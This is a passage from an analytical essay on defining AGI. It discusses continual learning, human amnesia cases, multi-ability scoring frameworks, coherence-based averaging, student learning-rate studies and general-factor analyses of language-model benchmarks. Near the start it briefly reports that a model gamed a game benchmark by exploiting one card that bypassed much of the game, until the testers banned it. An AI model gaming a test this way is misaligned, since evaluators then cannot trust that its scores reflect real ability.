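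The newest deployed models seem better at this. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays the opening of an obscure board game ten times, and only the better of its last two scores counts. Once the software has compressed the earlier text, the model can keep specific information only in its notes. In the first experiments, scores stayed roughly flat however often a model played. But by October 2026, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten plays than with two, and other leading models reached two or three more. Epoch AI also tried 18 plays but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference. The high scores themselves are weaker evidence of learning than the improvement with practice. GPT-6 Astra first did very well by exploiting a single card that bypassed much of the game, and Epoch AI then banned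 the card.

Professional work remains harder. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains tasks that more than fifty experts helped write, each with five levels that build on one another. The best of 17 systems passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 per cent of the tasks. A system might fail simply because the work is difficult, so improvement after feedback and revision is a better sign of learning. The typical system's completion rate rose by only 5.3 percentage points.

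### Could notes and long contexts be enough?

A definition of AGI could require lasting learning without specifying where a system stores what it learns. Silver and Sutton take this position in a footnote, where they allow adaptation by any means, such as weight changes or in-context learning.

Patel's saxophone story is meant to show that written instructions can't replace practice, but every pupil in it is a beginner. A professional saxophonist who read a page about how a bandleader likes solos played could probably use most of it that evening. In the tasks Patel complains about, language models are more like the professional, since they can already edit text and lack only his preferences. The story is more convincing for skills that people can't put into words, which may include some of an editor's judgement.

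Notes also fail for ordinary engineering reasons. In one of Lenton and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before the puzzle was known. Those entries included the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. Better software could fix that, but the selection problem does not by itself explain why even good notes gave no measurable help with new rules. That result is the best evidence so far that notes and weights serve different functions.

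Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks training a model's weights could work much like human learning. He suggests that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are already shrinking. In another reply, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a gradual path in which developers retrain a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day.

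### People who can't form new memories

Henry Molaison's case is a counterexample to the claim that lasting learning is necessary for intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had taken place. Two years after the operation he scored 112 on an IQ test, above the average of 100, and few people would say that he had stopped being generally intelligent.

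One answer is that Molaison had not lost all lasting learning. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, and he improved over several days although he didn't remember having done it before. He is therefore an imperfect match for a frozen model, which gains no skill from practice. But it is hard to believe that people would have judged him less intelligent, rather than just more forgetful, if he had failed to improve at tracing too.

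Another answer is that Molaison was intelligent because he had already learned for 27 years. That is true, but a language model has also learned a great deal before its release. If past learning is enough in his case, an advocate of continual learning needs some other reason to exclude the model.

Molaison's case is much less of a problem for Patel, because Molaison could not have become the editor Patel wants. Lasting learning may be necessary for most jobs without being necessary for general intelligence. A definition that requires continual learning implies that Molaison lacked general intelligence despite his above-average IQ, whereas a definition that lists many abilities can count his loss as a very low score for long-term memory.

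### A frozen system that does better work

A system that never learns from use can also outperform one that does. In Asawa and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro did learn, gaining 6.2 per cent when it had the full record of its earlier work. Its average score was still lower than that of GPT-5.4 starting afresh on every problem.

Advocates of continual learning can reply that a frozen system's advantage won't last. If the frozen system does 80 units of work a week, and a learner starts at 50 and improves by 2 a week, the learner matches its weekly output after 15 weeks and has made up the lost work after about 30. This assumes that the learner keeps improving and that nobody replaces the frozen system, but developers release better models every few months. An office that always uses the latest model may see steady improvement even though no model learns anything there. These models would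 still miss whatever is peculiar to that office, such as Patel's taste in clips, unless the developer trained on it.

If a developer retrained a model every day, as Kokotajlo imagines, it would be hard to say whether an office using the model had a new system each morning or one system that learned overnight. In Chollet's view, the learner would include the developer's whole training operation.

### What "continual learning" covers

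People who argue online about AGI forecasts disagree about whether continual learning includes learning from little data and applying the lesson to new situations. Some take the term to include both, pointing out that a useful worker has to adapt in real time from very few examples. Others use the usual technical definition, which is learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. That definition sets no limit on how much data each task may take, so a system could meet it and still learn thousands of times more slowly than a person. It also doesn't require anything learned on one task to help with another.

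The narrower use is clearer, because learning from little data and remembering what was learned are separate abilities. Rosa learned from little data but forgot, while Tom needed plenty and remembered. With its guided notes, GLM-5.3 Flash retained what it had learned but didn't get measurably better at new puzzles. Patel himself distinguishes two questions in the interview with Sutskever. The first is why models need so much more data than people. The second, which he calls "more like continual learning", is why they are so hard to teach without an explicit reward for each lesson, when a junior researcher can learn by watching and talking to a senior one.

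But Patel's standard for success in his June essay combines them all. He wants an AI that learns on the job in any white-collar work "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". A system could meet the technical definition of continual learning and fall far short of that standard.

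## The view that general intelligence consists of many abilities

Pluralists about general intelligence think any good definition will name several abilities, including learning. Patel's ideal editor, for example, has to learn quickly, remember what he learned and work out what an audience likes. Pluralists expect anyone who defines general intelligence by learning alone to misjudge any system that learns well but does other things badly.

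### Equal learners with unequal abilities

Two AI assistants on trial at a clinic might learn equally well, each picking up the new admissions form from the same five examples. Only the first can also recognise a patient's rash in a photograph, remember that he had the same complaint last month, notice that he plays down his pain when his wife is listening, and tell when to stop and fetch a nurse. The two would be equally intelligent under a definition based on learning alone, but few people who had worked with both would agree.

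Chollet could reply that the second assistant might still acquire these skills. It may acquire some of them, but a system that can't take in images will never recognise a rash, however efficiently it learns. He could also say that his formula covers a range of tasks, so an assistant that fails every task with photographs gets a lower score. This is a better reply, but it means the score depends on perception, memory and social understanding as well as on learning. The clinic also couldn't tell from the single figure which of these was missing.

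Pluralists can add that people, too, can lose one ability and keep others. Molaison, for example, could no longer form new memories but kept his high IQ. Even Chen, who wants one universal definition, says the usual definitions often overlook creativity, social intelligence and planning.

### Ten domains from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed pluralist definition, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard. It builds on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, helped to develop.

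CHC theory comes from more than a century of giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. It has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a scene quickly. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and the top layer is a single general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues score only the lower two layers. They sort the abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each and count a system that scores all 100 as an AGI.

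| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
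| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both out of date, and the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues has no scores for newer models. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 19 came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. None came from long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero. To pass the tests in that domain, a system must, for instance, remember the name of someone it met yesterday or format a balance sheet by a standard agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this gap "amnesia"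 and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

Storage also covers most of the learning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the capability to continually learn new information, so their definition does require the lasting learning that Patel wants. On-the-spot reasoning includes two more abilities that involve learning, induction (finding the principle behind a pattern), worth 4 points, and adaptation (the sorting task in the table), worth 1. With the 10 points for storage, learning accounts for 15 points, so a system that failed all of it could in theory still score 85.

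### Where DeepMind puts learning

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks. Shane Legg co-wrote both, although he and Hutter had earlier preferred not to specify which abilities an intelligent agent needs.

The first, from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, is widely known as "Levels of AGI". It separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one matches the 90th percentile. "Exceptional" comes next, followed by "Superhuman", which means better than everybody. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only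 Emerging for most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated them "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the term in that sense.

Morris and colleagues say that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. They nevertheless name the ability to learn new tasks as one of the "key prerequisites" for generality, along with knowing when to ask a person for help. These positions are compatible if learning is something a system can do. A machine that knew every existing card game but could not learn a new one would lack a capability, whatever went on inside it. But a system could fail every learning task on a long list and still pass most of the others, so the rule about "most" tasks does not ensure that a system can learn.

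The framework also has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

The second framework, from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

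Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties and divide it into six kinds: forming concepts, linking things that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, watching others, practising, and picking up languages. They treat memory as a separate faculty, though they admit that the two are hard to test separately. A system that can recall old facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a fact and later loses it has a memory problem, like a clerk who forgets the invoice rules every week.

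Burnell and colleagues give no total score. They propose giving the same unpublished tests to a system and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then showing where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. Few good tests exist yet for learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to get more of them.

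Both frameworks could easily set a standard that most people would fail. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be. They don't, so the real share is larger, but still well under half. Morris and colleagues compare a system on each task only with adults who have the relevant skill. A typical accountant is not also as good as the typical translator and the typical chemist, so if the list includes specialist work, no human being is a "Competent" general intelligence. Lists of abilities, too, can therefore fail Wang's requirement that an average person should satisfy the definition.

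### What an average hides

Averaging scores across a list of abilities can oversimplify general intelligence as badly as defining it by a single capacity. If one system scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, and another scores 60 on all ten, the first has the higher arithmetic mean, 81 to 60. But the first ranks lower by geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, because its single zero makes the product zero.

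| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Ten at 60 | 60 | 60 |

Which system is more generally intelligent depends on which ability the first system scores zero on. Most people would still choose the first system if it couldn't keep a musical beat, but they would probably choose the second if the first couldn't reason. Neither mean can give both answers, because neither depends on which ability has the zero.

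Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90 per cent overall while scoring zero on memory storage and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. However, most people who quote their work are likely to remember only the total.

### A measure that punishes gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the average. He objects that it lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another, and uses a family of means in which a number *p* controls how far this is possible. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>,

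*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*<sub>*p*</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

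| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current figure of Hendrycks and colleagues.)

GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the mean from falling to zero. His result corresponds to a replacement of a millionth of full marks. With a thousandth, the geometric mean would be 31, and with a hundredth it would be 39. No memory test could tell a system at a millionth from one at a thousandth, so much of this figure, and some of the final 24, depends on which small number he chose.

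The measure also rises sharply when a system improves in its weakest area. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, to 61, while its geometric mean rises from 16 to 55.

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with an engine that has defective parts. This is right for some pairs of abilities, since a person who can't hold three facts in mind will struggle to reason about them. But GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, so a complete gap in one domain did not hold back every other. Whether a weakness limits performance depends on the task, and a formula that uses only the scores can't take the task into account.

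Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test, are closer to his score of 24 than to 58. Versions of the model solved about 10 and 18 per cent of the puzzles. For GPT-4 he uses a different test, on which it got about 6 per cent, close to his 7. These matches are weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability measure different things. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the first without affecting the second.

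Any measure that penalizes gaps depends on how finely abilities are divided, because with enough subdivisions almost anyone would score zero somewhere. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that its score falls to 19 if the parts of that domain are combined with a weighted geometric mean, because the model scored zero for adaptation. The same method lowers its hearing score from 60 to about 1, because it understood speech but failed at rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart.

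A deaf person would score zero for auditory processing, so her geometric mean would also be zero. Even her arithmetic mean could not exceed 90, short of the 100 that signifies AGI. Yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues avoid this result by allowing that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes another way to avoid averages. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result there. This prevents strengths from hiding gaps, but a small difference can decide the result. If every threshold is 60, a system with ten scores of 60 passes, while a system with nine scores of 90 and a single 59 fails.

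### Whose abilities, and how many

Kriuk objects that a list of capabilities "is never complete". Existing lists support his objection, because they differ even when they are based on the same theory. One standard version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight, on the ground that human thought depends on having a body. Under that weighting, a system without a body that scored 90 on everything else would get 45 overall. The same system would get 90 under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme if it scored 90 in all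 ten of their domains.

The weights within a domain can look just as arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues give 1 point for drawing circles quickly with a computer mouse, the same as for planning. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations, and they weighted the domains equally to emphasise breadth. Breadth is a fair reason to weight the domains equally, but it does not make planning and mouse control equally important to intelligence.

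An incomplete list of abilities can still rule systems out. If most adults can do something and a system can't, the system doesn't match human generality, whatever else the list omits. Passing every item proves much less. Burnell and colleagues accept this asymmetry. They call their list of ten faculties a starting point, and would want further scrutiny even of a system that reached the 99th percentile on all of them.

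Critics also object that the lists copy human psychology. CHC theory groups abilities according to how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. An adult who writes well can almost always name the missing letter in "do_r", but GPT-4 got full marks for writing and none for letter tasks like this one, partly because such models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Groupings that work for people can therefore lead someone to assume wrongly that a machine with one ability in a group has the rest.

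Pluralists can answer that human beings are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and that a definition of human-level AI has to refer to human abilities. This justifies using people as the standard, but doesn't settle how to divide up their abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into working memory, storage and retrieval, which together account for 30 of the 100 points. Burnell and colleagues avoid the split between short-term and long-term memory, because it describes mechanisms in the human brain that may be irrelevant to a machine. They ask only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

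### Could a bundle of specialists pass?

Kriuk also objects that a collection of narrow capabilities "is not obviously the same thing as general intelligence". Suppose engineers build ten programs, one for each of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, and an eleventh that sends each question to the right program. Together they could score 100 if every question belonged to a single domain.

Many questions require several abilities at once. Explaining why a character in a film lied, for example, takes sight, hearing, working memory and an understanding of what other people believe. Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks that mix abilities for this reason, and Burnell and colleagues made problem solving and social cognition separate faculties. A bundle of specialised systems that passed such tests would need parts that work closely together. It is then less clear why being a bundle should count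 against it, since the human brain also has specialised parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues still object to passing by "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, it might keep months of notes in a very long context window because it has no lasting memory, or search the web because it can't reliably recall what it knows. They argue that such workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, a long enough test would expose them. If a workaround passed even that test, a definition based on proficiency would give no reason to mark the system down.

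Burnell and colleagues accept tools more readily and want to test the whole system, including whatever its developers built in. They acknowledge that a system that looks up historical events online demonstrates search rather than memory, and that a better harness would make the same model count as more intelligent. At a minimum, they would give the people in the comparison group the same tools.

The bundle has a weakness that can't be detected with a fixed list, because engineers will have to add another program when a new skill is needed, while a good learner will acquire the skill itself. Nobody needed to control a mouse pointer in 1900, and some skill that nobody needs today will be ordinary in thirty years. Pluralists can rightly reply that this is why their lists include learning. But learning can add to almost every other item, whereas perception doesn't give a system new kinds of reasoning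 and speed doesn't give it new knowledge. That is a good reason to give learning more than one place in ten. The other nine are still necessary, because a learner needs senses to take things in, memory to keep them and judgment to decide what is worth learning.

Aguilera Briones remarks that DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain score and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities, rather than three estimates of the same one. If that is correct, adding domains to a list will not make it a measure of learning efficiency, and even a perfect measure of learning efficiency would not show what a system can do today.

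### Prediction and the umbrella

Chen's own proposal shows how a definition based on one capacity can come to need a second. It began with prediction alone, which he likes because it is simple and testable and helps explain how people plan.

He objects that defining intelligence as prediction ignores what people do about their predictions. Two people look at the sky and correctly predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella, and the other gets soaked. If intelligence is only prediction, they are equally intelligent. A weather-forecasting program would also qualify as intelligent, although it does nothing with its forecasts.

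Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", which he calls the Extended Predictive Hypothesis. The second ability, "gainability", requires that the benefit come from the prediction. Someone who expected sunshine but happened to have an umbrella in her bag would stay dry in the rain, though not because of her prediction.

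Chen then distinguishes two kinds of prediction. Spontaneous prediction is slow, and people use it for tasks such as planning a journey. It requires knowledge of the world, sound reasoning and a readiness to revise expectations in light of new information. Reactive prediction is fast and relies on recognising patterns, as when someone jumps out of the way of a lorry. He thinks current AI systems mostly have the reactive kind.

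The definition is still one sentence, but it now covers knowledge, reasoning, revision, pattern recognition and the ability to act for one's own benefit. Several of these are also on the pluralists' lists. Chen can reply that his parts, unlike the items on a list, form a chain in which knowledge and reasoning produce a prediction that guides an action. This is an advantage because it explains why the parts belong together.

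Treating general intelligence as many abilities leaves the problem of how to weight them. Suppose one person correctly predicts rain on nine rainy days out of ten but takes an umbrella on only half of those nine, while another predicts it on six and always takes one. The first predicts better, but the second stays dry more often, on six days rather than four or five. Anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how much predicting well counts relative to acting on the prediction.

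## Is learning ability one thing? Evidence from people and machines

The weight given to each task matters less when abilities are positively correlated. If one system learns every kind of task more efficiently than another, it scores higher whatever the weights. A definition by learning efficiency therefore gives a meaningful single score only if systems that learn one kind of thing efficiently tend to learn other kinds efficiently too. Otherwise, an evaluator could still calculate an average, but it would mostly reflect the evaluator's choice of tasks.

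Whether the tendency exists is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between people and machines.

### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look as different as vocabulary and mental rotation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general factor, *g*, which is the top layer of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

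Psychologists calculate a factor from the correlations among tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. In the simplest case, every one of *n* tests has the same correlation *r* with every other, and a single factor accounts for this share of the differences in scores:

share = [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*] / *n*

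The share is 55 per cent for ten tests with correlations of 0.5, and 10 per cent, or one test's worth, for ten unrelated tests.

The correlations are well established, but not everyone thinks they reveal a single capacity. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan argues that intelligence tests reflect a culture's values and conditions at a particular time. Schoolchildren now pass calculus classes and learn some programming, which people a few hundred years ago could not have done, but he does not conclude that the children are more intelligent.

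His example also shows why *g* is not direct evidence about learning. A test measures a person's skill on the day they take it, regardless of how much practice that skill took. Fast learners may do well on every test because they have learned more from the same schooling, in which case *g* would be largely a product of learning ability. Testing this requires measuring people while they learn.

### What people gain from practice

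In 1921, Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Woodrow (1938) had 56 people practise seven tests for 39 days and also gave them intelligence tests. In his 1946 review *The Ability to Learn*, he concluded that the ability to learn was not the same as intelligence. People who gained most on one task did not reliably gain most on others or score highest on intelligence tests.

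That seems to refute his earlier definition, but gains are hard to measure. Woodrow himself pointed out in 1938 that equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability, and he thought a better scale would considerably change his results. A student who goes from 55 to 65 per cent correct gains ten points, and so does one who goes from 85 to 95. Many researchers prefer log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On that scale the first student gains 0.42 and the second 1.21, almost three times as much.

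Measurement error is the other difficulty. Suppose scores on a test would correlate at 0.9 if people took it twice under identical conditions, and scores before and after practice correlate at 0.8. If scores are equally spread out before and after practice, the reliability of the gains is only (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Two sets of gains with that reliability would correlate at about 0.5 even if everyone's true gains on the two tasks matched perfectly. Weak correlations between gains are therefore poor evidence that people have no general ability to learn.

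In 2009, however, Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues reported that people who were good at learning arbitrary associations tended to score higher on *g*, even after allowing for working memory and mental speed. But learning associations is only one kind of learning.

Brain-training games cover more kinds of task. Steyvers and Schafer (2020), in *Inferring latent learning factors in large-scale cognitive training data*, analysed learning curves from 36,297 people across 51 tasks on the website Lumosity. Their model could use a person's curves on some tasks to predict that person's entire curve on another. With so much data, chance is an unlikely explanation.

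Their result supports a partly general ability. They found one general factor and several task-specific factors, which reflected differences between areas such as attention, spatial processing, language and mathematics. The general factor showed mostly in the later stages of practice, so it is uncertain how much of this factor is *speed* of learning. Someone may score high after long practice by improving quickly or by having a higher ceiling, and Chollet's formula would reward quick improvement much more than a higher ceiling.

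### Students who start apart and improve together

Kenneth Koedinger's group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find out what fast learners did differently, but could hardly find any. *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) used 1.3 million observations of 6,946 learners from 27 datasets. The learners, from late elementary school to college, were practising mathematics, science or languages with educational software.

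The researchers divided each course into small skills, such as multiplying before subtracting, and fitted a straight line to each student's progress:

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

After a lecture or a reading, the typical student began at about 65 per cent correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80 per cent. The table compares students at the 25th and 75th percentiles, first by starting level and then by learning rate.

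| Position in class | Correct at the start | Attempts needed to reach 80% | Gain per attempt | Attempts needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Ranked by starting level* | | *Ranked by learning rate* | |
| 25th percentile | 55% | 13.1 | 1.7 points | 7.9 |
| 75th percentile | 75% | 3.7 | 2.6 points | 6.9 |

Students who started poorly needed more than nine extra attempts, while those who learned slowly needed only one. Learning rates varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024) found the same pattern in over 15,000 students working on six mathematical topics. All three researchers work for the company that makes the software the students used. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports the same pattern in college chemistry.

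If these estimates are right, learning efficiency explains little of why some students know more than others. But the estimates don't show that learning ability is one thing, because the model gives each student a single learning rate for the whole course. Suppose Ana's rate is 0.13 on half the skills and 0.05 on the other half, and Ben's rates are the reverse. Both average 0.09, so the model would treat them as equally fast, although each learns some skills more than twice as fast as the other. Near-identical averages could mean that everybody learns alike, or that people learn different skills quickly and the differences average out.

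The estimates are also in dispute. *Critique of Paper*, an online reply, objects to calling the level after a lecture a *starting* level. A student who gets 75 per cent right after one lecture may have learned more from it than one who gets 55 per cent. In that case the model has counted some fast learning as prior knowledge. Koedinger thinks the better starters had met the material earlier, for example by measuring out fractions while making pancakes at home. Testing students before the lecture as well as after it would help to separate what they already knew from what they learned in it.

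In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) found that the slopes used to estimate learning rates were affected by how often students practised each skill, which ranged from a handful of times to hundreds. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through 300 attempts is flatter than one through the first ten. Software that moves students on once they have mastered a skill also tends to give fast learners fewer attempts. When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent across 20 datasets, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed.

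Lee and colleagues also fitted short and long runs of practice separately. In one high-school geometry course, a student one standard deviation above the average learned about 1.4 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it in the long runs, and about 3 times as fast in runs of ten attempts or fewer. They don't regard either figure as the true one and consider it an open question how much students differ. Simpson's team used the same kind of model on the same kind of data, so their replication doesn't answer this objection.

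Even Koedinger and colleagues found that students' learning rates varied more than twice as much in language courses as in mathematics, and more than five times as much as in science. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* says this is because two of the language programs, on Chinese vocabulary and the use of "the", relied on memory, which differs from person to person. Mathematics students may be able to make up for a poor memory by spotting patterns or reasoning.

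Koedinger also suspects that students' learning rates vary more without good software, because some students are better than others at checking their work and seeking help. The study is limited as evidence about general intelligence because its software chose the exercises, corrected mistakes and offered explanations. An independent learner has to manage without this help.

### Exploring and exploiting

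The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks some abilities work against each other. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) starts from a choice that every learner faces. A diner can exploit what she knows by returning to a reliable restaurant, or explore by trying a new one that may be better. The same choice arises in thinking, where someone can make small changes to a theory that works fairly well or consider very different theories, most of which will be wrong.

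Gopnik argues that human childhood is a protected period for exploring. Young children are impulsive and bad at planning, but they try things that adults don't. In one experiment, she and her colleagues gave preschoolers and adults a machine and a set of blocks. Placing a block on the machine brought either a reward or a penalty, depending on a combination of two features. For instance, black striped blocks brought a penalty, while white striped and black spotted ones brought a reward. After one bad result, adults tended to assume that a single feature, such as being black, had caused it. They avoided every block with that feature, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. The children kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

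The children's method scores lower at first. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of block, three of which add 1 to the score while the fourth subtracts 3. After a first loss, an adult who avoids everything black gains an average of 0.5 for each block offered. A child who tries everything averages 0. If the child works out the rule after eight more blocks and then avoids only the harmful kind, she averages 0.75 and catches up with the adult after 24 blocks. In a shorter game the adult scores higher, although only the child has learned how the machine works.

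Age doesn't affect all learning in the same way, either. In another set of experiments, people had to infer an unusual rule about a machine or an unusual explanation of somebody's behaviour. Teenagers were much less likely than younger children to accept the unusual rule about the machine, but they were more flexible than both school-aged children and adults when explaining behaviour. A single score for learning ability would hide this difference, because one kind of learning got worse at the age when the other improved.

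Gopnik acknowledges that these experiments are exceptions. Adults almost always beat children on laboratory tasks, which usually have a set goal and so favour focus and planning. Researchers agree more widely that children and adolescents explore more than adults, though *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* describes the cause of this decline as unclear.

Gopnik goes further and says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". The trade-off alone doesn't establish that. It shows that no *fixed* amount of exploration suits every task, but a learner could explore at first and exploit later, as many computer programs do. A machine can change its settings without growing up, but it has to judge when to change them, and no known method does this perfectly in a realistically complex world. So two machines could still differ in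 the tasks on which they judge this well.

### One large factor among language models

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ryan Burnell, later a lead author of DeepMind's ten-faculty framework, did this with three colleagues in 2023. They found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported a dominant factor, which they named "artificial general ability", and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

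More recent studies have found a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six domains of creativity.

| Study | Models | Factors | Size of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | Three | 33% of the variance that the tests share |
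| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | One general, one smaller | 65.6% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, March 2026 | 156 | One | 75% of all variance |
| *AGC-Bench*, July 2026 | 83 | One | 81.5% of all variance |

The first percentage isn't comparable with the others, because it leaves out what is specific to each test. The studies also used different models and tests, so the rising figures don't show that AI is becoming more unified.

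Epoch AI also found a dominant dimension when it analysed benchmark scores in 2025. It nicknamed a weaker second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out for doing relatively well at agentic tasks and relatively badly at vision and mathematics.

A large factor makes a single score for *performance* quite informative. Someone who knows a model's scores on nine of the usual benchmarks can make a good guess about the tenth. Pluralists must accept this, although a model can still have a serious gap in something the benchmarks don't test.

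### What size and shared training can explain

Some models may do better than others on every test because one ability underlies all the tests, or because those models had far more training. Suppose a school gave the same arithmetic and spelling tests to children aged five to fifteen. The scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both, even if, among children of the same age, those who were good at arithmetic were no better than average at spelling.

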